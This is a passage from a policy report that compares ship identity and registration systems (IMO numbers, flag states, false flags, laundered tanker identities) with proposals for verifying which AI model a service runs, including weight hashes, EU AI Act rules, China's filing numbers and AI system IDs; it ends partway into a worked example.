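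| Change | Hash of the main weights file | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in a new file format | Differs | Same |
| Lower numerical precision | Differs | Usually close |
| Fine-tuning | Differs, unless the new weights are in a separate file | Differs on some subjects |
| New system prompt | Same | May differ a lot |
| Router sends some requests to a smaller model | Differs for those requests | May differ for those requests |
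| Developer points the name at new weights | Differs | Depends on the update |

The router, software that picks a model for each request, is the hardest of these cases because no single set of weights corresponds to the name. Similarly, a ferry passenger buys a crossing at a certain time and the company decides which ship to use, but the port can still record which ship sailed. A routed AI service could label each answer with the model that produced it, although the customer would have to trust the label.

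### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" also appeared on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the model people could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena then added the released model, which did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place and reports that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaderboard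 votes partly measure taste, so the gap does not show that the released model was less capable by the same margin.

Meta had not exactly used a false name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the label included the word "Experimental" and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But the entry did not tell readers that its score belonged to a different model from the one on offer. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer.

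The claim about the developer was true, and people were confused only about the version. A hash would have distinguished the two models, but the public could compute one only from the released file. Once people could read answers from both models, they could easily see the difference in behaviour.

### Anthropic's serving faults

The three bugs that Anthropic reported in September 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) were almost the reverse of the Llama case, because customers had asked for the right model by its correct name.

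According to Learn Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial restatement of the company's report, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming context window of one million tokens (words or parts of words). From 5 August, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic on 29 August, and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

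The other bugs affected how servers produced text. A bad configuration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disrupted the step that narrows the choice of the next token to the most likely candidates.

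Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips and tries to keep the quality equivalent across them, so a single model name covers several implementations even when everything works. A hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout the two text-generation bugs.

Testing the answers might have found the routing bug, but only with some luck. If the misrouting was random, a customer who sent 100 test requests while the rate was 0.8% had about a 55% chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once. At a rate of 16%, ten requests would have been enough for a chance above 80%. Even then, the test could have missed the bug, because a misrouted request could still get a good answer.

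### The European rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, so officials need a rule for when a modified model has a new provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the answer depends on who makes the change.

A model stays the same model when its original provider changes it. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. This is similar to the machinery-space rule, with the pre-training run in place of the engine room. The Commission chose a broad definition because techniques such as quantisation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

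Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential for large-scale harm). As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third as much computing as training the original. If the original took 3×10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁴ operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

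The limit never applies to the original provider, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects other companies to exceed it only in exceptional circumstances, and those that do must document only their own modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

One objection is that the amount of computing used to modify a model does not measure how much its behavior changes. The Commission partly allows for this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant, and that the one-third figure only creates a presumption. The rule for original providers has no such allowance. GPT-4o before and after the update that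 made it flattering would count as one model, as would Meta's two versions of Maverick, if each pair came from the same pre-training run. That may be a reasonable way to decide who owes the regulator documents, but it does not help a customer judge whether last month's safety test still applies.

The Act uses a different test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. EU lawmakers have agreed to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses hypothetical cases to show how hard the test may be to apply. In one, a personnel department changes how the software scores applicants and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, which may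 change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated.

Schnurr also imagines a hospital where one AI system's risk scores feed into other systems. The supplier updates the first system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A ward alarm that relies on its scores may then work less well, but checking the alarm's identity would not reveal the problem because the alarm itself hasn't changed. To detect this kind of change, the hospital would need a record of every system in the chain and its version.

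### One ship, many copies

The biggest difference between ships and models is that a ship can be in only one place. If two ships use the same IMO number at the same time, at least one of them is using the wrong number. S&P Global describes duplicate numbers as rare in its *Help/FAQ* and asks anyone who finds one to report it immediately. If two states register the same ship, its status in the records becomes "unknown". The wartime checks also relied on a ship being in only one place. The ship that Devonshire stopped could not be Polyphemus if the real Polyphemus was in New York.

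A model can lawfully run in thousands of places at once. The Commission's guidelines list public downloads, cloud services and copies on a customer's own machines among the normal ways to supply a model. If two hosts report the same hash at the same time, the duplicate identity therefore doesn't show that either report is false.

A set of weights is therefore more like a ship's design than like a ship. The British could not have worked out which ship they had found from even a perfect description of the design that Doggerbank shared with its sister ships. Similarly, a hash can identify the weights exactly without identifying the host, the system prompt or the machine.

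A closer equivalent to the IMO number would be a unique number for each deployment, linked to the host, the hash of the weights and the configuration. Two deployments of the same model would then have different numbers. But a host could close a deployment with a bad record and open another in minutes, while a shipowner would have to replace an expensive ship or falsify its identity. The record would therefore also have to follow the host, as IMO company numbers follow shipowners, although starting a new company also costs much less than replacing a ship.

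The developer of a model with private weights can restore part of the missing check by publishing a list of its licensed hosts. A host not on the list would then have to explain where it got the model. An open-weight model has no such list because anyone who accepts its licence can download and run it.

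## Ship registers, flag-state papers and false registration

A developer's list of licensed hosts would be a simple register, and customers would have to trust whoever kept it, as ports, insurers and fuel suppliers do with ship registers. The second premise of the maritime analogy is that an accountable body keeps a true record under each permanent number. For a ship's nationality, that body is the flag state. Some flag states keep genuine registers but barely supervise the ships in them. Fraudsters also sell registrations that no state has granted. In the hardest cases, a ship uses an official record that belongs to another ship.

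### What a flag state certifies

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships and requires it to give those ships documents that prove their nationality. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but doesn't define the term. Guinea relied on this phrase to argue that it did not have to recognise the nationality of the tanker Saiga, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the argument in 1999. It held that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, as the IMO notes, and that other states cannot use its absence to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor supervision can report the ship to the flag state, which must then investigate.

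A 1986 UN convention would have set common standards for ship ownership, management and registration, but it has never come into force. To do so, it needs 40 member states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

Article 94 requires a flag state, in return for its authority over a ship, to exercise effective control over administrative, technical and social matters. A surveyor must also examine each ship before registration. Registration should therefore mean that the state has accepted responsibility for the ship and that a qualified person has looked at it.

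A ship carries a certificate of registry as proof of its nationality. To get one, the owner supplies evidence of ownership and, if the ship previously had another flag, a deletion certificate from the old register, which is meant to stop the ship from having two nationalities at once. The registry can also read the Continuous Synopsis Record, a running history that stays on board when the ship changes flag. Each flag state adds a document listing the ship's name, IMO number, owner, manager, classification society and the dates its registration began and ended, so a missing period should be noticeable. If a ship is presented as newly built, the registry has no earlier documents to compare.

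Classification societies do much of the technical work. A society issues a certificate of class under its own rules, and many flag states also authorise societies to survey ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf. The registry's staff may never see the ship. The owner normally chooses and pays the society, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in financial auditing.

### Open registers and weak supervision

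More than 70% of the world's merchant fleet, measured by carrying capacity, sails under open registers, which accept foreign owners. These registers first attracted owners with low taxes and lighter rules, but being open is now a poor guide to a register's quality. Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected open registers despite limited resources. They can rely on offices in major shipping centres, reputable classification societies and their power to remove substandard ships from the register.

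Registries still have an incentive to be lenient, because owners can take their fees to another flag. Boling and colleagues point out that close monitoring costs a registry money and drives away owners who want little regulation. IMO can recommend better practice but cannot penalise a state that ignores the advice.

In 2018 Gabon authorised a private company in the United Arab Emirates to run its ship register. By 2024 the register was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage because of the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil, mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025. A flag state may earn little from this business. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet the country expected only NZ$66,000 a year from the whole register. Cameroon, which had recently become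 the shadow fleet's largest flag by capacity, promised a purge under pressure from the EU, according to Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries*, reposted from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List.

A registration from a lax register is still valid, and the name, number and registered owner may all be correct even if the ship is unsafe and badly insured. But nobody can assume that a competent surveyor has examined the ship, and the details may be out of date. The central records kept under the IMO number have a similar weakness, because they depend largely on operators to report changes. Boling and colleagues found ships whose operators had reported nothing for suspiciously long periods. Many entries also lacked the ship's length and breadth, which analysts need to compare a ship with a satellite photograph.

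### Fake registers and expired registrations

IMO's secretariat counted 529 ships flying false flags before the IMO Legal Committee met in April 2026, including 356 that no classification society had classed, according to Master Mariners' *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the total had reached 587 by late November. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at IMO in 2017, when it complained of about 73 ships using its flag.

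Some of these ships kept flying a flag after their real registration expired or the flag state ended it. Others have papers from a registry that was never real. An IMO statement reprinted in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026) describes criminals who build convincing websites, forge certificates and pose as a country's maritime administration. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* reports that the maritime analytics company Windward identified 20 fraudulent registries. France found a website for the maritime administration of Matthew Island, an uninhabited volcano in the South Pacific, although no ships turned up with its papers.

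The secretariat's note broke the total down by claimed flag. These are some of the cases that Master Mariners lists:

| Claimed flag | Falsely flagged ships | What came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Comoros | 83 | Several webpages and forged certificates |
| Guinea | 39 | The government denied authorising an "Alfa Register of Shipping" |
| Botswana | 17 | The country has no ship register |
| Tonga | 13 | The country closed its international register in 2002 |
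| Benin | 13, down from 33 | A fake website for the maritime administration |
| Malawi | 8, down from 27 | A fake registry, which the government reported to INTERPOL |

Article 90 of the convention gives every state, coastal or landlocked, the right to sail ships under its flag, so the flags of Botswana and Malawi are not false just because those countries have no coast.

A fall in the number of ships claiming a false flag may only mean that they have switched to another. Infomarine reports that 22 oil and gas tankers claimed Botswana's flag in January 2026 and 15 did in February. Five of the tankers that had stopped claiming it were now broadcasting Madagascar's flag instead. Madagascar's government had also warned IMO about a fraudulent registry. Gambia removed 72 ships from its register and stopped accepting new ones after it discovered forged certificates. Early in the year after the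 removals, 19 ships were still transmitting radio identities that began with Gambia's country code.

The total is a snapshot and probably too low. According to S&P Global's *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance* (2025), the company marks a flag as false only after the flag state confirms that the ship is not legally registered there. If a government is slow to answer, the ship stays off the list. The mark also disappears when the ship registers under a new flag. Some of the recent increase may come from better reporting, since almost 40 states have now told IMO about misuse of their flags.

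False flags are rare in the world fleet. IMO reports that its public database covered more than 200,000 active ships in 2022, so the 587 falsely flagged ships are about 0.3% of the total. False flags are much more common in the shadow fleet, where Lloyd's List found more than 300 among roughly 1,570 oil and gas carriers, about one in five. An odd-looking certificate is therefore much stronger evidence of fraud on one of these tankers than on an ordinary container ship. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* cites research by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which found that 113 shadow-fleet ships sailed under false flags at some point between January and September 2025. They carried 11 million tonnes of oil worth $5.4 billion.

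Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the flag state whether it issued it, but they need to reach the right office. A web link on a forged certificate may lead to the forger's own website, which falsely confirms that the certificate is valid. For this reason, IMO has been building a directory of official registry contacts since 2019, and it asks governments to state which bodies may register ships for them. A customer checking a host's licence to run an AI model would need an equally reliable way to reach the real developer.

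Not everyone makes the enquiry, and some businesses used to accept the certificate alone. Fuel suppliers can no longer rely on the certificate to screen ships for sanctions, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026), and they risk sanctions themselves if they supply a listed ship. Classification is a useful second check because two thirds of the ships in the April count had no class. But the other 173 had some form of class, so a class certificate doesn't prove that the flag is real.

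IMO's database lists false flags under a ship's permanent IMO number, so investigators can follow a tanker from a false Botswanan flag to a false Madagascan one. Its operators can escape that history only by getting the ship another number.

### How Talent Ace got a new number

The cargo ship Xin Sheng Hai allegedly carried North Korean coal in August and September 2017, in breach of UN sanctions. The people behind it then obtained an IMO number for a nonexistent ship called Talent Ace. This is the simplest form of identity laundering, and Boling and colleagues call it the first reported case with links to North Korea.

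Documents later found on board indicated that the network had presented Talent Ace as a ship that had never had an IMO number. It gave the invented ship the same gross tonnage as Xin Sheng Hai and a build date one year earlier, so the record would fit the real hull. The company that issues the numbers, then called IHS Markit and now part of S&P Global, assigned an official number, IMO 8793873, which passes the check-digit sum. The new name and number went onto the hull and superstructure. On 14 December 2017, the ship's transponder began sending the new identity, six hours after transmissions under the old one had stopped.

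The false record helped the operators get real services. Togo registered the ship, a classification organisation in Asia reportedly worked for it, and a German insurer may have covered it. The painted number matched the papers and the broadcast, but South Korean authorities still detained the ship when it entered the port of Gunsan on 13 January 2018, a month after the switch.

The tanker Kingsway operated under a false identity for much longer. The UN Security Council sanctioned it in December 2017 for transferring fuel to a North Korean ship, and Taiwan refused to let it into Kaohsiung the following month. In January 2021 it anchored at Kaohsiung for a month under the name Shun Fa. South Korea detained it in May 2021.

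Kingsway's operators seem to have worried about how well the record matched the ship. They had obtained two invented identities, one for Kingsway and one for a slightly shorter tanker, Twins Bull. At first Kingsway used the record with the shorter length. In late 2018 the ships swapped identities, and for two days both sent the same IMO number. The port authority or the Mongolian registry, which listed both invented ships, could have caught this mistake. The issuer later marked one of the two numbers as "never existed".

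### How Subblic used another ship's record

In February 2018 a surveillance aircraft photographed the tanker now called Subblic transferring oil to a North Korean ship. Subblic never broadcast its own identity again. Its operators got it a clean one with the help of a second tanker, in a scheme that Boling and colleagues pieced together from satellite images, tracking data and registration records:

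1. Between December 2016 and September 2018, a yard in Thailand rebuilt the deck of Smooth Sea 28, a tanker from 1986, until it looked like a different ship.
2. Smooth Sea 28 sailed to a shipyard in Fujian, China. Maritime records show that four days after it arrived, the yard launched a new tanker of similar size called Smooth Sea 22. There was no new tanker, but it received an IMO number.
3. On 2 January 2019 Smooth Sea 28 left the yard and its signal disappeared. Three minutes later and about 300 metres away, Smooth Sea 22 transmitted for the first time. The old tanker now had a new identity, and no ship was using its original one.
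4. In March the company that owned Subblic took over the original identity, by then renamed Hai Zhou 168, and the name reappeared on tracking systems. A satellite image from May showed that the ship using it was Subblic, with its deck repainted orange.

Subblic reportedly delivered oil to North Korea at least 17 times in 2019 and 2020. Its operators could also share the clean identity, Hai Zhou 168. Another tanker with North Korean links, Xing Ming Yang 888, used that name near Kaohsiung in May 2020, and Subblic took other false names when the identity was in use.

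Parts of this account are inferred, because the application for Smooth Sea 22's number is not public and outsiders do not know exactly which documents were forged. But the three-minute gap between the signals is hard to explain if there were two ships, and the satellite images support the account of the later switch to Subblic.

The record for Hai Zhou 168 began as an accurate description of a real ship with a clean history. A bank could have checked the number and the owner and found nothing wrong, because the deception was that a different ship was using the record. A valid record shows that someone issued an identity, but not that the ship in front of an inspector holds it.

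An AI register would have the same limit. Even if an entry correctly named a model's developer and linked to genuine safety tests, a host could cite it while running something else. This would be easier than what Subblic's operators did, because they needed an identity that no other ship was broadcasting, whereas several hosts can use the same model name at the same time.

### What the number's issuer failed to confirm

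Boling and colleagues counted 11 cases of identity laundering, very few compared with the 60,000 or so ships in world trade, but their count includes only the cases that analysts caught. The method is also harder to spot than a stolen radio identity, because the operators plan the handover so that no two signals conflict.

In the cases they examined, the numbering system had failed to establish three facts about the applicant:

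- the ship existed
- it had never had an IMO number
- the details and documents in the application were true

Boling and colleagues concede that the second is difficult to check from a photograph, because someone would have to recognise a disguised ship among tens of thousands. They propose several simpler measures. Applicants would have to fill in every field, add the hull and engine numbers, and send photographs of all four sides and the deck. Staff would ask flag registries and classification societies to confirm a sample of certificates. Operators would send new photographs and details at regular intervals or lose their registration. IMO would publish the photographs, the ships' dimensions and a list of cancelled numbers.

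These measures alone would probably not have stopped the Smooth Sea 22 application. Photographs would have shown a tanker with a newly built deck, as the applicants intended. Calling the shipyard would have been of little use, because the yard had apparently helped with the fraud. An engine number would have helped only if the applicants had given the real one and someone had already recorded it for Smooth Sea 28. Boling and colleagues think an in-person inspection would have immediately revealed the ship's age.

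Regular photographs would have been more useful later, for identifying Subblic. If the record for Hai Zhou 168 had contained recent pictures of the rebuilt Smooth Sea 28, a port official could have compared them with the tanker at anchor. The operators might have sent pictures of Subblic instead, but anyone who compared those with the earlier pictures could have asked why the ship had changed.

### The 2026 registration guidelines

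IMO's Legal Committee approved new *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026) for flag states in April 2026. The guidelines recommend that a registry identify a ship's owner from company papers, lists of shareholders and passports, and screen everyone involved against UN sanctions. The registry should check the ship's IMO number, past names, builder, year of construction and dimensions against the documents and outside databases. It should also read the Continuous Synopsis Record and confirm the ship's class and insurance with reputable third parties. It may register a ship provisionally based on a certificate showing who owns the ship and that the ship is free of debts, but it should see proof of deletion from the old register before making the registration permanent.

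Other recommendations would help people outside the registry. Certificates should have security features such as watermarks or QR codes, and flag states should offer a web page where anyone can confirm a certificate in real time. A state should answer promptly when another state asks whether it has deleted a ship from its register. If it deletes a ship for fraud or for breaking the rules, it should also notify the company that issues IMO numbers.

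None of this advice is binding on flag states. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, reports that the committee did not reach full consensus on national sanctions or on parts of the due diligence. Many delegations wanted a single set of guidelines that also covered fraudulent registries, but the committee left that for later. In a related discussion about unlawful shipping, delegates said the main problem was poor implementation of existing rules rather than a lack of rules.

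The advice will probably help most against forged certificates. A fake registry will ignore it, but a port or insurer with access to a genuine confirmation page could expose a forgery in minutes. The advice helps less against lax registers, because a registry that profits from leniency can carry on as before.

A ship with a laundered identity would pass several of the recommended checks. A supposedly new ship such as Smooth Sea 22 has no earlier register that could issue a deletion certificate, and its IMO number would match the database because the database contains the false entry. The survey before registration is a better safeguard, and article 94 already requires it. A surveyor who boarded Smooth Sea 22 could have noticed that the "new" tanker was more than 30 years old. But a flag state can delegate the survey to a classification society, and Talent Ace reportedly obtained classification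 services under its false identity.

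## Registers of AI models and what they record

No organisation issues permanent numbers to AI models as S&P Global does for ships. The nearest equivalents to a ship register are an EU database of high-risk AI systems and China's list of generative AI services. Both exist mainly to help governments supervise companies. To confirm which model is answering, a customer instead needs a reference value to compare with the running system, such as a hash of the weights or a sample of the model's normal answers.

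### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products (Annex I) or, with some exceptions, if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. According to *EU Database Registration Requirements*, the provider of an Annex III system must enter it in a public database before selling it or putting it into service. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public bodies that use a high-risk system add their own entry, which links to the provider's.

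Providers write their own entries. Under Annex VIII of the AI Act, each entry must include contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a concise account of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still in service (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, 2026). If an outside assessor, known as a notified body, has examined the system, the provider adds a copy of the certificate. Most providers of Annex III systems can assess themselves, so many entries will have no certificate.

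Notified bodies resemble classification societies, but a provider may have less say in choosing one than a shipowner does. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the European Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

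The provider identifies the system by its trade name and any further reference that makes it traceable. This reference could be a version number or a hash, but the annex requires neither. The annex also has no field for the general-purpose model inside the system. A company that sells recruitment software could replace one language model with another, and a job applicant who looked up the software might see no change in its entry.

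Few of these entries are due yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules due to start that August. Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Provisional Text* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Lawmakers also argued over providers who decide that their Annex III system is not high-risk, which the Act allows under certain conditions. These providers have to register too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The digital rights network EDRi was among 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals who objected. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* argues that the change would have let a provider stay out of the database simply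 by claiming an exception. The final law keeps the requirement but asks for less information. Registration matters for verification because outsiders can't challenge a provider's claim unless they know the provider has made it.

### Documents for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before then. The 2026 amendments delayed only part of the Act and rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act.

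The developer prepares two sets of documents. Regulators can request the fuller set, which covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date, licence, training data, computing used and estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation results and a description of any fine-tuning. The other set goes to companies that build the model into their own products, and includes the maximum size of inputs and outputs and the versions of relevant software. Neither set is public, and developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set unless the model has systemic risk.

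These documents describe a model much as the dimensions in a ship's record describe the ship. An inspector with access to a host's machines could use the parameter count to catch a small model sold under a larger one's name. But the documents are not required to include a hash, and fine-tuning usually leaves a model's size and architecture unchanged, so the same documents would fit both the original model and an altered copy.

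### China's filing numbers

China's filing rule for generative AI is the closest counterpart to the number painted on a ship's hull. A company must file with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. An app that only calls a filed model through an API goes through a lighter process, which Chinese officials call registration rather than filing.

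The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes how a company files:

1. It gets a form from the provincial internet regulator and carries out its own safety assessment.
2. It submits details of its training data, moderation, blocked keywords and API, along with test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional moderation rules switched on and some without.
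3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company can change the model or the paperwork and try again.
4. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, repeats the review and issues a filing number.

An app that calls a filed model does not need a safety assessment report and receives an "online number". The regulator publishes these numbers in a list that it updates regularly.

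By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Under the notice, apps already in use should also display the name of the model they use and its filing or online number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Under Guangzhou's guide, companies "may" display the number, so either the rule has tightened or local officials describe it differently.

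A user can look up the displayed number and see whether it exists and which company filed it. This would expose an invented number or one that belongs to a different model, but not an app that displays a real number and sends requests to another model, because the app's operator controls the web page that shows the number.

The filing number probably doesn't identify a version either. In September and October 2026 the regulator added 133 filed services and recorded a change to the details of one. The companies behind more than 1,000 services almost certainly updated more than one model in those two months. If so, a filing number stays with a service through most updates, much as an IMO number stays with a ship through a refit.

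The test accounts may be more useful for verification than the number. Officials can compare the two kinds of account to see how much of a service's behaviour comes from the added moderation and how much from the model. If they saved the answers, they could ask the same questions a year later and compare the results. But Guangzhou's guide describes tests only before launch, and the public has no access to the accounts.

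Chinese organisations can also pass a filing number along the supply chain. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for campus AI projects, asks anyone who has fine-tuned an existing model for that model's name, website and filing number, who filed it, and whether it is Chinese or foreign. It also asks where the project runs. It's only a campus form, but it records the base model, which the EU database does not.

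Chinese regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers non-compliant products in general, so it is a poor guide to how many displayed a false number or none.

### Proposals for a register of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), the best-known American proposal, suggests that governments keep a confidential register of models with capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then the most advanced model available. Staying out of the register would carry a strong penalty. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights. A developer that gave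 false or inadequate information would face substantial penalties, including removal from the register.

It would also be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered large model. This would give customers a reason to ask a developer for evidence of registration, as a fuel supplier asks for a ship's papers. Experience with fake ship registers suggests that customers would need a reliable way to confirm the evidence with the government office. Even confirmed evidence would not show which model a host was running.

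McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes a central national database of the most advanced models. It would hold commercial and safety information about the models and the companies that deploy them, and developers would have to report a model before releasing it to the public. The information about deployers is a useful addition because customers often have doubts about the host rather than the developer.

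Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A register built on this principle would resemble the IMO's company numbers. It would not need to define when an altered model becomes a new one, and a developer could not escape its record by renaming a product. But it would give customers no reference value for any particular model. A government that adopted this approach could still publish those values in a list of models under each company's entry.

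### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each "instance" of a model its own ID. An instance is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because of the user's instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

The ID would consist of an identifier and some attributes. The basic identifier has the form

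system_identifier:instance_identifier

The first half of the ID is the same for every session with a given system, and the second half is unique to the session. If the deployer (the company that runs the system for users) switches to a different underlying model, the first half should change. A fine-tuned system would also get a new system identifier, linked to that of the original system. The suggested attributes are a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

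Chan and colleagues illustrate those links with a telephone scam. A user sets up an AI agent, which creates several more agents through different companies and has them call victims. The telephone company stores each agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Police could probably also trace the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also use software that issues no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect calls without one.

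An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Subblic's operators used a genuine record in this last way when they took over the identity Hai Zhou 168. Encrypted connections address alteration, and digital signatures address forgery. Chan and colleagues suggest countering the misuse of genuine IDs by binding each ID to the system's output with C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from.

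These protections work against outsiders but do little against a dishonest deployer. If a host runs a cheaper model and signs an ID naming the expensive one, the signature is still genuine, and the ID still arrives unaltered and bound to the answer it was issued for. The customer would have to trust the host, a problem Chan and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

An honest deployer's ID can also be out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card could have passed every authenticity check and still misdescribed the running version.

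### Objections to registers

The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that complying with the high-risk rules has been more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. A register with a separate entry for every version and configuration would need far more updates than the EU database. Hadfield and colleagues limit this burden by covering only the largest models. Automation would also help, since a developer's release software could compute a hash, sign it and send it to the register.

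Developers may also object that registration exposes trade secrets. Hadfield and colleagues answer that only the government would see the commercial details, and they contrast this with a draft of the AI Act that would have put such models in a public database. But a customer cannot compare a running model with a record that only officials can read. Publishing a hash of the model's weights avoids most of this conflict, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

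Surveillance is a more serious objection, at least to IDs for individual sessions. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident reports could identify a user, and that a government could force a deployer to disclose who was behind an ID. Businesses could also track an ID across services, as they do with cookies, and treat some users worse because of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose valuable targets. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. Services could slow down requests without an ID instead of refusing them.

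Checking which model is running doesn't require most of this information. The system identifier, which is the same for every user, would be enough to look up the model's entry. The session identifier poses most of the privacy risk and is mainly useful for investigating what a particular agent did.

Open-weight models are harder to cover because the developer can register the original but not every copy, and a person who runs a model at home has no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites. The service could give an ID to anyone who asked, but it would still need a way to find out which model the person was running. Anyone with the public file could at least check that the register had the right hash.

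Dishonest companies might not register. Hadfield and colleagues expect this and see it as useful, because a company that avoids a simple requirement draws attention to itself. This works only if nearly all honest companies register, because otherwise a missing entry could just mean that a harmless developer forgot.

### Military and national security systems

Some operators can legally stay out of the registers. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company runs them. This exemption covers only systems with no other use, so the same commercial model could run in a hospital system that appears in the EU database and in a military system that does not. China's filing requirement covers services offered to the public, so a closed military system would fall outside it even without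 a special exemption.

Some AI systems are exempt from registration, just as warships are exempt from the IMO's numbering scheme. An outsider who finds no entry for a system therefore can't tell whether the operator has broken the law or is exempt. The EU partially exempts police and border agencies, which must register their high-risk systems, but in a section closed to the public.

### A worked register entry

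Suppose a developer called Northlight releases a model, Heron 2, and a host called Portway sells access to it. Portway runs an 8-bit copy with its own system prompt and filters. The table shows what a third party would need to verify Portway's claim to be selling Heron 2, and whether existing systems require that information. "No" means the item is not required.

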